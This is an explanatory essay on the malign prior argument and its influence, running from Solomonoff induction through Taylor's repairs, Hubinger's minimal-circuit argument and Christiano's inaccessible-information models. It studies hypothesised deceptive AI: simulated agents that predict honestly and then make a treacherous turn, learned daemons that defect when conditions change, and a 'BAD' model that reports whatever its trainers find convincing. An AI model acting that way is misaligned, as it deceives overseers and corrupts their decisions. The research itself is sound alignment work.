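# How the malign prior argument shaped later AI alignment research

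## What is the malign prior argument?

The malign prior argument is a claim about Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts what the programs with the most weight print next. Theorists often treat it as the ideal way to learn from experience and use it as a standard for judging methods that a real computer can run. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), argued that the method is flawed because some short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings may evolve. Some of these beings may have reason to predict our data accurately for a long time and then deliberately get an important prediction wrong.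 Christiano thought that such beings probably control the largest part of the predictor's output whenever people use it for important decisions.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because no program can calculate the weights exactly. Alignment researchers still took the argument seriously because several proposals of the time relied on roughly this kind of predictor. Researchers later suspected a related problem in trained neural networks. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) expanded on Christiano's post with examples and rough counts of program size, and much of what follows draws on it.

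### The universal prior

A prior is an assignment of probabilities that a reasoner starts from, before any evidence comes in. Solomonoff's is easiest to picture as an experiment with coin flips. Take a computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits in place of a program. The chance that the flips happen to spell out one particular program of 10 bits is 1 in 1,024, and in general a program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The universal prior of a string x, also called the Solomonoff prior, is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

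P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The sum counts each program only up to the point where it finishes printing x, to avoid double counting. Each program serves as a hypothesis about where the data came from, and each extra bit of length halves its weight.

The predictor compares the probabilities of possible continuations. In Xu's example, the string so far is 0101, and the probability that the next bit is 1 is P(01011) divided by the sum of P(01010) and P(01011). A very short program prints 01 over and over, which supports 0 as the next bit. Programs that print 01011 need some further instruction to break the pattern, so they are longer, and the predictor gives 0 a much higher probability. In effect, each new observation eliminates all the programs that printed something else, and the remaining programs keep the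 same weights relative to one another.

A program's weight in the universal prior depends only on its length, so a program that runs for a trillion years gets the same weight as an equally long one that finishes at once. Xu points out that a program that repeats a step 2^10 times can be simpler by this measure than one that repeats it 2^9 − 1 times, because the larger number is easier to write down. Length also depends on the choice of programming language, or reference machine. An interpreter can translate between any two languages, so this choice shifts program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. There is therefore a family of universal priors, one for each reference machine, and a program that is long under one may be very short under another.

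### Dominance and the error bound

The universal prior owes its reputation to a property that theorists call dominance. For any prior Q that a computer can calculate, there is a constant c, greater than zero, such that

P(x) > c · Q(x) for every string x

Schmidhuber (2002) likewise states that the universal prior exceeds any computable rival up to a constant factor that does not depend on x. This is because the list of all programs includes programs that calculate Q. The shortest of these has some length K(Q) and enters the mixture with a weight of about 2^(−K(Q)), so c can be roughly that weight.

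A bound on error follows in two lines. Suppose that a predictor gave probability r to the bit that in fact occurred, and charge it log₂(1/r) bits for its surprise. Certainty in the right answer costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10. Since the probabilities of successive bits multiply, the charges add up, and the total over a whole string x is log₂(1/P(x)). Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives

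log₂(1/P(x)) < log₂(1/Q(x)) + log₂(1/c)

The last term is approximately K(Q), so the universal predictor's total loss never exceeds Q's by more than about K(Q) bits, however long the sequence runs. For example, if Q predicts perfectly and its program is 1,000 bits long, the universal predictor can put less than half its probability on the truth fewer than 1,000 times, because it loses more than 1 bit each time. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, notes that a similar bound holds for a version that considers only programs up to some length and running time. Because of these limits, a computer could in principle run it.

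This guarantee is remarkable for a method that starts with no information, but it applies only to the total error and doesn't specify which predictions will be bad.

### From short programs to agents with a motive

In his post, Christiano imagined that in 2020 people build a camera for an AI system, collect the bits it produces, condition the universal prior on them, and use the resulting predictions for economically significant decisions. One hypothesis, which this report calls the honest hypothesis, is the one the builders have in mind. Its program contains the laws of physics, the starting state of our universe, and instructions for finding this camera in that universe and turning what its sensor registers into a stream of bits.

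The second half of the honest program, which locates the sensor whose data it predicts, takes many bits to specify. Nothing in fundamental physics distinguishes the Earth from other planets, and a single sensor on the Earth is even harder to pick out. Christiano concluded only that the honest program is long enough that a shorter one could also fit the data.

Xu lists four ways a program could predict what a person at a keyboard will type next. It could simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, simulate the whole Earth, or simulate the universe from its beginning and then pick out the typing. Simulating the universe may well take a shorter program than simulating the Earth, because a universe can start in a simpler state than a planet that already has a long history, and running time doesn't count against a program. The fourth way is to simulate a different universe whose inhabitants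 have a reason to simulate ours, and to print what they report.

Xu uses a programming example to show how an indirect program can be the shortest one. He imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times in a row, except inside quoted text. Programs written directly in this language are about ten times as long as in ordinary Python. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to type exec once, with each character repeated ten times, and then put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. If the inventor of the language had added a security feature that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass it. Similarly, a sufficiently simple universe with helpful inhabitants could play the role of exec for the universal prior.

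The argument that such universes exist, and that their inhabitants would do this, goes in steps.

**A world that produces life may take very little code to specify.** Christiano guessed that Turing machines (the simplest standard model of a computer) with only two to four internal states can probably implement physical worlds rich enough for life. Given enough time, living things may appear in such a world and spread until they control most of it. Researchers in this debate call them consequentialists, meaning agents inside a hypothesis that choose their outputs for their effects, not followers of the school of moral philosophy. Xu estimated how many bytes it would take to specify such a world. He started with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Programmers have competed to write it in as little code as possible, with entries ranging from 6 to 96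 bytes. To the shortest entry he added 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that reads out one cell at intervals, which makes about 16 bytes, and he widened this to a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weak part of the estimate because it assumes that an eight-by-eight square of cells could lead to intelligent life, which is, by his own account, a non-expert's guess.

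**The inhabitants discover that they can influence the prior.** A civilization that lasts long enough may complete its physics and find that its universe has a very short description in some programming language. It then knows that its behaviour contributes to the universal prior defined by that language. Xu gives the example of a program in the prior that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there is not. People could control that program's output by moving iron. The program is far too complicated to carry much weight in the prior, so a civilization that wanted to influence the prior would look for the simplest ways anyone might read bits out of its universe, such as sampling a cell close to the starting pattern, and concentrate on controlling those. It could use many such channels at once.

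**The inhabitants have a motive to manipulate the predictions.** Whoever controls the predictions that people act on can influence what those people do. In Xu's most pointed example, a user asks the predictor which computer program to write and run next. The inhabitants could make the answer a program that serves their values, or even one that recreates them in the user's world. Christiano's argument does not require every civilization to try this. If only one in a thousand does, that adds about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) to the hypothesis's complexity, which he considered a minor penalty.

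*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a later post by a critic, quotes Christiano's description of how the inhabitants choose their targets. They look across the universes they care about for places where someone is using the universal prior to make important decisions. They favour users whose version of the prior gives a lot of weight to the inhabitants' own universe, because they have the most leverage over those users. Then they pick one of these places at random, weighted by importance, work out what data the user there will observe, and send that data out through their channel.

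To keep any weight, the program must match the user's data bit for bit. The people simulated inside it therefore predict honestly, perhaps for a very long time, and distort the output only when doing so could sway a decision in their favor. Christiano called this moment the treacherous turn. The program contains only a few physical laws, a starting state and a rule for reading out bits. The deception adds so little to the program's length because it comes from the people those laws give rise to, not from explicit instructions.

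### The anthropic update

So far the inhabitants' program has no obvious advantage over the honest one, since both have to describe a universe and then pick out one particular stream of data from it. Christiano's claim that the inhabitants win rests mostly on what he called the anthropic update. The inhabitants reason that someone is feeding the data to a predictor and acting on the result, which narrows down what the data could be.

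Almost all possible bit strings matter to nobody, but a few are the observations of a civilization that has invented the universal prior, chosen a reference machine, and decided to rely on it for something important. Agents inside a hypothesis care only about those few strings, so they can concentrate on predicting them and be wrong about all the others. The honest program describes a universe and then a location in it, without using the fact that an important prediction is being made there. Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* explains that agents inside a hypothesis can update on the fact that the string goes into a Solomonoff inductor with a specific prior, while Solomonoff induction cannot make that update on its own.

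Xu suggests that between one universe in a million and one in a billion might use a reference machine that favours a given civilization, so a civilization that ignores all the others gains a factor of a million to a billion in the places it cares about. If one decision in a thousand is important, that adds another factor of a thousand. Together, the two factors are worth about 30 to 40 bits. He also estimates that the observations behind any such decision carry at least a megabyte of information. Any program that fits them must then be about a million bytes long, which makes the 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with life in it negligible by comparison. Xu admits that this last estimate may have the reasoning backwards. None of these figures is a measurement, but they illustrate the kind of quantity the argument depends on.

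Christiano also made the point more generally. Let q be the distribution of all the data that important users, anywhere, feed into the universal prior. Averaged over those users, no predictor can achieve a better logarithmic score than q. To the extent that the inhabitants succeed in their attempt to reproduce q, their share of the total weight can only grow on average as data come in. Christiano thought this share started high, plausibly above one part in a million or a billion.

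To reproduce q equally well, a program with no civilization inside it would have to contain definitions of the universal prior and of what makes a decision important, written in the language that defines the prior. Christiano expected these definitions to take more bits than a simple physics in which life evolves and works them out for itself. Critics have since disputed that expectation, among other steps in the argument.

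### A worked count

The comparison is easier to follow with figures. All the numbers in this table are invented, and only the method is real.

| Part of the hypothesis | Honest (bits) | Malign (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical laws and starting state | 200 | 200 |
| Finding the camera and decoding its signal | 150 | – |
| An output channel that the inhabitants can control | – | 60 |
| Odds that they attempt this at all (1 in 1,000) | – | 10 |
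| Odds that they pick this camera's data out of all their possible targets (1 in 2^60) | – | 60 |
| **Total** | **350** | **330** |

The fourth and fifth rows give odds in bits because a choice with probability 2^(−60) of matching our situation reduces a hypothesis's weight by the same factor as adding 60 bits to its program. The fifth row also includes the anthropic update. The honest program must single out this camera from everything in its universe, which takes 150 bits. The inhabitants choose from a much shorter list, the data streams on which somebody is about to base an important decision, so singling out the camera takes them only 60 bits.

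The malign hypothesis's total is 20 bits lower, so its weight is 2^20, or 1,048,576, times greater. Both hypotheses have so far reproduced every bit from the camera, so the evidence has not changed this ratio. When their predictions differ, the predictor will favor the malign hypothesis and give the honest one a probability of about one in a million.

The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. If the controllable channel takes 90 bits to specify instead of 60, the honest hypothesis is ahead by 10 bits, or 1,024 to 1. Twenty bits is less information than three characters of ordinary text, and nobody knows the true lengths nearly that precisely. In the argument's favour, the inhabitants can search for the most favourable users and the channel that takes the fewest bits to specify, while the honest program must describe one particular camera, however awkward that is.

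### Why the error bound gives no protection

Dominance may seem to rule this out, because the honest hypothesis is in the mixture and is always right, and the predictor's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's loss by only about 350 bits.

Under the invented figures, if the next bit answers a momentous question and the honest hypothesis predicts 0 while the malign one predicts 1, the predictor puts about 99.9999% on 1, and the users act on it. If the true bit then turns out to be 0, the predictor loses 20 bits and the malign hypothesis is permanently eliminated. If these were the last two hypotheses left, the predictor would already have lost about 330 bits while learning everything else about the camera, so its total loss would be 350 bits, which the guarantee allows.

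Logarithmic loss penalizes a wrong pixel in a picture of a corridor as much as a wrong answer about which program to run. This hardly matters for an ordinary forecaster, whose errors fall more or less at random, mostly on trivial things. But the inhabitants of a simulated universe can choose where their errors fall. They can predict a billion unimportant bits perfectly and concentrate all the error that the bound allows on the one prediction worth corrupting. Eliminating the offending program afterwards doesn't help the users much. If they have already built and run a machine based on the corrupted prediction, the correction comes too late, and other simulated civilizations that chose a later moment to deceive may still be in the mixture.

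### Why alignment researchers cared in 2016

Alignment theorists considered entrusting important decisions to an uncomputable predictor because they wanted to state precisely what a very powerful AI should aim for, and nobody could write down human values as a formula. One way around this was to define the goal indirectly, as whatever people would conclude if they had enough time to think. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. For example, the essay *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good the writer would judge that world to be "after an idealized process of reflection".

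A definition like this needs a way to get from people as they are to the conclusions they would reach, and the obvious candidate is prediction. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed what was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, though he did not think it adequately solved the control problem. His proposal lets the imagined deliberation run until it has probably settled. He thought this required only the ability to predict what would happen as people reflected, not a theory of how their minds work.

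Taylor describes a simplified case. People build an inductor, feed it bits from a sensor, and ask it to predict the next ones. Those bits will come from a person in a sealed room who thinks for a year and then gives an answer, so a good predictor gives its users the answer a year early. The users care only about a short stretch at the end of the data, and they cannot check the forecast against the true answer until a year after they have read it and perhaps acted on it. Both features make the forecast a nearly ideal target for a simulated civilization looking for a prediction to corrupt.

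Xu describes an extreme case, which he credits to Christiano. In what Xu calls a "hail mary", a desperate humanity might use the universal prior to construct the utility function (the formula an AI maximizes) that will govern the entire future. No prediction could matter more, so none would attract more effort from the inhabitants of simple universes, and Xu expects that the resulting goals would probably be theirs. The argument was therefore a practical problem for proposals of this type, as well as a puzzle about the foundations of induction. Even if the person in the sealed room reasoned impeccably for a year, the machine would still adopt an answer written by those inhabitants.

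## How did researchers first try to make induction safe?

The first disagreement under Christiano's 2016 post was about how many AI designs the problem affected. One commenter, apparently the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, read him as saying that it affected only exotic designs that depend on the universal prior, so a designer could avoid it by building something else. She argued that most realistic AI systems would have the problem too.

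Any realistic AI has to reason abstractly about its environment, because the environment is far more complicated than the AI and can't be emulated directly. If the AI concluded that an alien superintelligence, which Kosoy called Mu, had strong incentives to simulate it, it would be rational for the AI to believe that it was probably inside Mu's simulation and to expect whatever Mu would choose to show it. This could happen even if nobody had programmed the AI with the universal prior. Researchers later called this kind of manipulation an acausal attack, because Mu has no physical contact with the real AI and influences it only through the AI's reasoning about what Mu would do.

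One possible defence was updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy that would work out best across all the situations it might be in, instead of first deciding which situation it is probably in. An AI in the real world can affect the whole future, while a copy inside Mu's simulation can affect very little, so the AI should act as though it were the original even if the copies far outnumber it.

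Kosoy accepted this for an AI that already knows its utility function. But an AI might have to learn its goals, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person wants from their behavior. Mu could then interfere with this learning by convincing the AI that the human it is watching is really a "muman", which pretends to be human but has Mu's values.

Christiano largely agreed. He replied that for now the problem would probably be a deal-breaker for any attempt to analyze an AI formally, and that something like the universal prior played a role in every credible proposal for recovering a utility function. They may still have disagreed about how severe the problem was and how likely a deeper understanding was to remove it, but he wasn't sure this affected what either of them should do.

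Another participant in the thread asked why a real AI couldn't refuse to think about Mu. Mu can tamper only with the AIs it simulates, so an AI outside the simulation that ignored the possibility of being simulated should learn the right goals. A person can decide not to worry about aliens, but a formal design needs a rule that picks out the simulation hypotheses from all the programs that fit the data, and it is unclear how to write one.

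### Taylor's repairs and their counterexamples

In early 2017, after conversations with Christiano and others, Jessica Taylor tried to repair the inductor itself. She was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* uses the example of the person in the sealed room. For each repair, Taylor looked for a way a determined civilization could get around it.

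The obvious fix is to have the inductor make the same anthropic update as the simulated inhabitants. In the worked example, if the honest hypothesis specified the camera from the same short list the inhabitants use, its total would fall from 350 bits to about 260, well below the malign hypothesis's 330.

Taylor suggested that a "naturalized" form of Solomonoff induction might do this. A naturalized inductor treats itself as a physical object in the world it is predicting. Roughly, it estimates which inductors in the universe have received the same bits so far, and what those inductors receive next. Nobody had invented such a method, but Taylor could still ask what would go wrong with it.

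She answered that aliens could build more inductors. Suppose that alien civilizations use some of their resources to guess which bits the humans' inductor will have received. They then build naturalized inductors of their own, feed them those bits, and follow the bits with a message that would let the aliens take over the humans' system if the humans' inductor predicted it. If the aliens guess well and build 999 such inductors for every real one, then 99.9% of the inductors that have seen these bits will see the aliens' message next. The humans' inductor can't tell which one it is, so it predicts the message.

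This attack now relies on the aliens making many copies of the inductor, rather than on short programs. Under what Taylor calls reasonable anthropic theories, the inductor is right to give the aliens' message a high probability. A comment under the post, which seems to be Kosoy's, makes the same point about people. If you think it likely that aliens have made copies of you who are about to see something very different from what you would see on Earth, it's rational to take seriously the possibility that you are one of those copies.

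The inductor could perhaps learn to recognize that the aliens' simulated humans are not real, but in Taylor's counterexample the aliens use real humans instead. A civilization could use some of the many galaxies for "zoos", physical planets much like those on which life evolves naturally. Nanobots on each zoo planet would influence what the person in the sealed room says. Most physical Earths would then be zoos, so a test for whether a planet is real would not help.

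An Earth that evolved naturally still has more influence over the universe than a single zoo does, so an inductor could weight each possible Earth by how much of the universe its decisions affect. But to calculate the weights, the inductor has to know in advance which parts of the universe are important. For example, if some regions of space are more habitable than others, inductors near those regions should count for more. Aliens could exploit any error in its measure of importance by giving their zoos access to a worthless region that the inductor counts as important. Taylor thought it would be very hard to get the measure right before the system could do induction at all. She was pessimistic about this approach, and so was Christiano when she talked to him about it.

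The same commenter replied that nobody needs to write down a measure of importance by hand, because an agent with the right utility function will act as if it is on the real Earth, where its choices matter most. But this brings back the difficulty from 2016. The agent has to learn its utility function from a teacher, and aliens who can corrupt its predictions about the teacher can corrupt the goals it learns. Kosoy then proposed splitting the problem into two tiers, first giving the true hypothesis a weight comparable to those of the malicious ones, and then acting cautiously wherever the hypotheses disagree.

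### Charging for computation

An inductor that needs to know what one person in a room will say shouldn't have to think about aliens. Taylor considered whether a speed prior could keep its attention on the room. A speed prior penalizes a program for running time as well as for length. In a simple version, it divides each program's weight by the number of steps t(p) that the program takes:

weight of p = 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p)

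A program that takes a million times as many steps as its rival then loses about 20 bits. In the worked example, both hypotheses would lose bits this way, because each simulates a universe from its beginning. The hope is that a third program would score better than both by modelling only the person and the immediate surroundings.

A penalty this mild may not be enough. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms and a human body roughly 10^28. If running time were proportional to the number of atoms, simulating the universe instead of the person would add only about 170 bits to the penalty. Describing a particular person from scratch probably takes far more bits than that.

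Taylor's own objection would apply to stronger penalties as well. A malign hypothesis can reason abstractly about how likely it is that Earth is in a zoo, instead of simulating the aliens' universe step by step, and that reasoning could be both short and fast. She imagined a program made of some simple physics and an algorithm similar to a logical inductor, a method MIRI researchers had devised for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. She admitted it wasn't clear how such hypotheses would fit into a naturalized inductor, but she thought it would be "pretty weird" if combining the two ideas solved the problem.

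One reader of the post didn't see how abstract reasoning could be enough, since the program would seemingly have to simulate the aliens to know which bits they will send. The reader also thought that a zoo Earth, whose data aliens control, should have less weight than an Earth that nobody interferes with, because it seemed more complicated. But the reader allowed that there might be so many possible zoos that together they outweigh the real Earth, even though none does alone.

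The objection is a good one, and it shows that the attack works only if understanding what the aliens would send takes much less computation than running their universe. Years later, participants in the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* were still disputing whether such a gap exists. Michael Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) focused on memory instead of time, and the later version of its safety argument depends on an assumption about how much memory different models of the world require.

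Taylor also discussed a severe penalty that some neural networks already impose on long computations. Christiano had pointed out that networks that don't reuse their weights (the numbers that determine what a network computes) are probably benign. Each step of computation in such a network needs its own weights, all set to the right values, so a long simulation would need an enormous number of them. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, by contrast applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The Game of Life likewise applies one rule to every cell, so a large enough convolutional network could run it, and Taylor noted that such networks have the same problem as Solomonoff induction. Taylor suggested studying networks without shared weights further, to see whether a similar argument could work for networks that do share them.

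### Taylor's departure from the machine-learning agenda

While working on these questions, Taylor was officially leading a different project. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) had announced a research agenda she wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, which set out eight problems in aligning advanced machine-learning systems. One of them, inductive ambiguity identification, was to train a system to detect when its training data leave a case ambiguous and to alert people.

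Taylor explained in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (June 2017) that she had stopped mainly because the problems were very difficult. She and her colleagues had chosen them because they looked important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong intuition about how to make progress. For some, it wasn't clear what mathematical statement would count as a solution. Her own work on inductive ambiguity identification seemed to her like a dead end in retrospect, though she wasn't highly confident of that.

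In her account, the malign prior was one of several subjects she found more rewarding to think about. She lists logical induction, the disagreements between Christiano and Yudkowsky, "the benign induction problem and weird philosophy related to it", and social epistemology and strategy. She thought she had mostly been right to spend her time on them. The malign prior therefore did not drive her away from the agenda.

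It did contribute to a broader change in Taylor's views. She had come to believe that the essential problems of AI safety, including benign induction, are philosophically as well as mathematically hard. Even after much thought, she found it hard to imagine what the premises or conclusion of a satisfying proof would be. She expected that researchers would need to make large changes to their basic concepts before they could pick the right problems to formalize. This fits her post on induction, where each repair led to a new question about which copies of an observer are real and which parts of the universe matter.

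### Could the smallest circuit be deceptive?

Christiano (2018) returned to the idea of penalizing computation in *Open question* and asked a more precise question about it. He imagined someone who searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and then relies on it for future predictions. The search might find what he called a daemon, a consequentialist that predicts well for reasons of its own, perhaps because it has realized that only good predictors survive. When conditions change, it may start to make predictions that serve its goals at the user's expense. This problem doesn't require a simulated universe, because the selected algorithm is itself the agent. Christiano didn't know whether the problem was real, but the uncertainty already concerned him because he was looking for a strong argument that alignment would work.

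He asked whether this could happen if the search always picked the smallest circuit that does the job. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates with no loops, so every operation needs its own gate and the smallest circuit does the least computation. There was some reason to hope this would prevent deception, because a deceptive program has to do extra work to keep checking whether it is still in training or can now safely defect. An honest program can do the same task without this check, so a strict enough penalty on computation should favour it.

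Evan Hubinger, working at OpenAI with Christiano as a mentor, argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that this hope fails. His argument assumes that a circuit can solve some set of natural tasks most efficiently by machine learning, which means searching for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then running it. It also assumes that the search finds a deceptive policy on at least one of those tasks.

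Tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data" illustrate the first assumption. If there are only a few such tasks, the smallest circuit is probably a table of the right answers. But the table grows with every task, while a learning algorithm can handle new tasks with the same circuitry. If each task added 1,000 gates to the table and a learner took a million gates in all (both figures are invented), the learner would be smaller once there were more than 1,000 tasks.

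Hubinger then combines all the tasks into one that contains every situation from the originals, with no action leading from one original task to another. A circuit meets the performance target on the combined task exactly when it meets the same target across the original set. The smallest circuit for the combined task is therefore the same learner as before, and on the bad task it still finds and runs a deceptive policy.

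The penalty fails because it applies to the learner and not to the policies that the learner considers. A learner that searches quickly need not search for fast policies. It may search for simple ones, since simple explanations often fit real data, and the problem with simplicity priors then recurs inside the circuit. Hubinger credits Christiano with the argument that a preference for simplicity can produce deception, and he writes that if simple explanations do tend to fit real data, his own argument is a direct reduction to the malignancy of simplicity priors. In *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026), a topic page on the forum LessWrong, abramdemski lists Hubinger's post among the variations on Christiano's argument.

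One commenter pointed out that the proof would work for any property in place of "deceptive" and doesn't use the assumption about search. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit that misbehaves. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and answered that the account of search was there to make the assumptions plausible. His conclusion therefore depends on how convincing that account is.

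Another commenter doubted this account. Programmers use machine learning for image recognition because they don't know how to write a recognizer directly, the commenter argued, but a directly written one would run faster if someone could find it. The commenter thought a strict penalty on computation should therefore remove the search along with the deception and leave only good built-in rules. Hubinger's counterexample was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. For a large enough set of such functions, it is hard to see what could beat gradient descent, which repeatedly steps downhill. The commenter conceded that a table of answers would not work for infinitely many inputs, but still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of good heuristics.

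Hubinger concluded that a penalty on computation might still be part of a solution, but couldn't be all of it unless someone found a way to make the circuit apply the same penalty to its own searches. He also noted that the argument about simplicity does not apply straightforwardly to real machine-learning systems.

Christiano found the argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question, but in a later comment he suggested a way to rescue the approach. He supposed that searching under the penalty is safe and works as well as any other search. A model trained this way might still run an unsafe search internally, find a predictor X, and report X's forecast. A person who has to judge the forecast and can't check it directly would mostly rely on X's good performance on its training data. But the model could have run the safe search instead and found another predictor, X*. If the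 person understands why safe search is better, they will trust X* wherever the two disagree, and training on their judgments will push the model toward X*. Christiano thought it was "totally unclear" whether this would work, but plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample shouldn't deter researchers from the approach.

### An overseer who knows what the computation knows

Christiano's rescue depends on a person who understands how the model reached its forecast. In 2019 he had already named a much stronger version of this requirement "ascription universality". An overseer, such as a person with a team of AI assistants, meets it by knowing everything that the computation under review knows. The name includes "ascription" because a computation such as a neural network does not come with a list of its beliefs, so somebody has to ascribe beliefs to it.

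The documented link between this idea and the malign prior is a citation in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. A January 2020 issue about universality as a possible solution to conceptual difficulties in alignment links to Taylor's post on induction.

Taylor's repairs all tried to stop malign hypotheses from dominating the predictions. With a universal overseer, the weights of the hypotheses would matter less, because if the inhabitants of a simulated universe knew that they were about to send a false prediction, the overseer would know it too and could reject it. But the inhabitants may belong to a civilization that has had trillions of simulated years to think, and the overseer would have to know everything relevant that they had learned in that time.

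## How did the worry move from Solomonoff induction to trained neural networks?

An overseer who falls short of universality will miss some of what a model knows. In *Inaccessible Information*, published on 3 June 2020, Christiano tried to work out which facts the overseer would miss. This time he wrote about ordinary machine learning instead of an idealized predictor, and he didn't mention Solomonoff induction. In a July post on better priors as a safety problem, he described the June argument as a much more realistic version of the one he had made about the universal prior in 2016.

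### Facts that training cannot reach

Christiano's main example is a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. People can train it by comparing its predictions with what she then says. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of her thoughts. But nobody can train it in the same way to report those thoughts, because there is no record of them to compare the reports with.

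One way a fact can count as accessible, in his account, is if people can check it directly with the help of other facts that are already accessible. A single possible check during training is enough. For example, an experimenter can test a claim about what Alice would do in some situation by putting her in it, but can't test claims about situations that no experiment can create.

The other way is transfer, where the simplest model that gives people some accessible facts probably gives them others as well. If the simplest way to predict tomorrow is an accurate physical simulation, running it for longer may also predict next year. Christiano thought this sort of transfer was "kind of dicey", and he didn't know whether long-term predictions were accessible.

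Accessible information starts with the facts people can check directly. It then grows to include any facts they can check with the help of those they already have. It also grows by transfer, which adds any further facts that the simplest models of the existing set get right. These two steps repeat until they add nothing new, and whatever remains is inaccessible. Christiano acknowledged that he was ignoring many nuances.

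Christiano's other examples are more practical. People can check the figure on a financial statement, but perhaps not how much money they really have. They can see what is on a computer screen, but not whether an intruder controls the computer. They can tell whether an argument convinces them, which is different from whether it is correct. In many such cases, a model that predicts the checkable fact already computes nearly everything needed to report the uncheckable one. It lacks only what he called the "last mile", some extra machinery for turning its internal representation into a description that people can understand.

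A commenter doubted that transfer belonged in the definition of accessible, because the simplest model that answers the checkable questions might answer the others falsely. Christiano replied that only correct transfer counts, so a model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kilograms has not made that weight accessible. The commenter answered that people who can't tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer have no reason to trust either. This seems right in practice. The definition classifies facts by what a model would report, and anyone who wants to act on a report they can't check still needs another reason to believe it.

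### M, M* and BAD

To explain why people can't simply train a model to report what it knows, Christiano compared possible models. M answers only questions about accessible facts, such as what Alice will say next. M* uses all of M's knowledge and adds a way of explaining it, so it can also tell people whether Alice is happy. The goal is to get M*, but the addition makes it at least somewhat more complex than M. A training process that favors simple models will therefore produce M unless something in the training counts against M.

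That much looks easy to arrange. M gives no sensible answer when people ask whether Alice is happy, and it won't produce a credible one by accident. Training can therefore reject M and keep M* by requiring correct answers wherever people can check them, and plausible, consistent answers everywhere else.

Unfortunately, a third model passes too. Training works with a loss function L(x, y), a formula that scores answer y to question x, with lower scores for better answers. The scores come from checks that people really carry out, so they are accessible facts themselves, and M can predict them. Christiano defined a model called BAD that exploits this:

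BAD(x) = the answer y for which L(x, y) is smallest

For any question, such as whether Alice is happy, BAD computes which answer would most satisfy the person training it and outputs that answer. Christiano called this the instrumental policy. When people can check the answer, the true one usually has the lowest loss, so BAD outputs it. When they can't, BAD outputs whatever people will find most believable.

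BAD can be much simpler than M* because M has already learned how people judge answers. BAD needs only a short instruction to ask M the substitute question, while M* needs new machinery to translate M's picture of Alice's mind into words. As an invented example, suppose M takes a million bits to describe, the translation adds 10,000 and the substitution adds 200. A prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit would then give BAD 2^9,800 times the weight of M*. Training could reverse this only if M* predicted better by a total of more than 9,800 bits, and it gains nothing on questions where the two models score equally well.

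If M understands little, BAD misjudges what the loss function rewards and may do much worse than M*. If M understands both the world and its own training, BAD should do at least as well as M*, and Christiano expected this to hold by the time models reached human level. He acknowledged some complications, such as consistency checks and people not being very good at lying, but thought the basic idea was "pretty solid".

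BAD may even score better than M*, because the truth sometimes looks wrong. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, a later explanation written under Evan Hubinger's guidance, gives the example of a model that correctly predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream today. The true reason is that Bob refuses ice cream every third day, but today is also cold, and "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days" is a more convincing explanation. A trainer who rewards convincing explanations will reward the false one. Careful trainers might remove every such mistake, but then BAD and M* would perform equally well, and Christiano thought that people might have little control over which one they got.

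Like the simulated civilizations of 2016, BAD chooses its outputs by predicting how the people who read them will react. But BAD aims only for a low loss and isn't waiting for a chance to take over. The danger in Christiano's example is therefore that people would mistake what they were inclined to believe for what the model knows.

The argument rests on reasoning about description length, and Christiano offered no experiment to support it. Researchers have since noticed something similar in everyday use of AI. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, observes that AI systems seem to be getting better at making their work look good faster than they are getting better at doing good work, especially on tasks that are hard to check. One would expect this from training that rewards whatever convinces the evaluator. It is weaker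 evidence for BAD, which knows the truth and reports something else, because a system can also produce bad work that looks good without knowing the work is bad.

### When missing facts become dangerous

Christiano argued that a model that can't tell people what Alice is thinking could be a disaster. His argument begins with competition. Suppose an AI can follow some plan A that leads to a world full of paperclips, the usual example of a worthless goal. Christiano hoped that every such plan has a counterpart, A*, that helps people get what they want in the long run without putting them at a disadvantage in the meantime. If most people built AIs that followed plans like A*, the others couldn't outcompete them. But people have to be able to recognize A*. They are in trouble if the fact that A leads to paperclips is accessible but the fact that A* leads to human flourishing is not.

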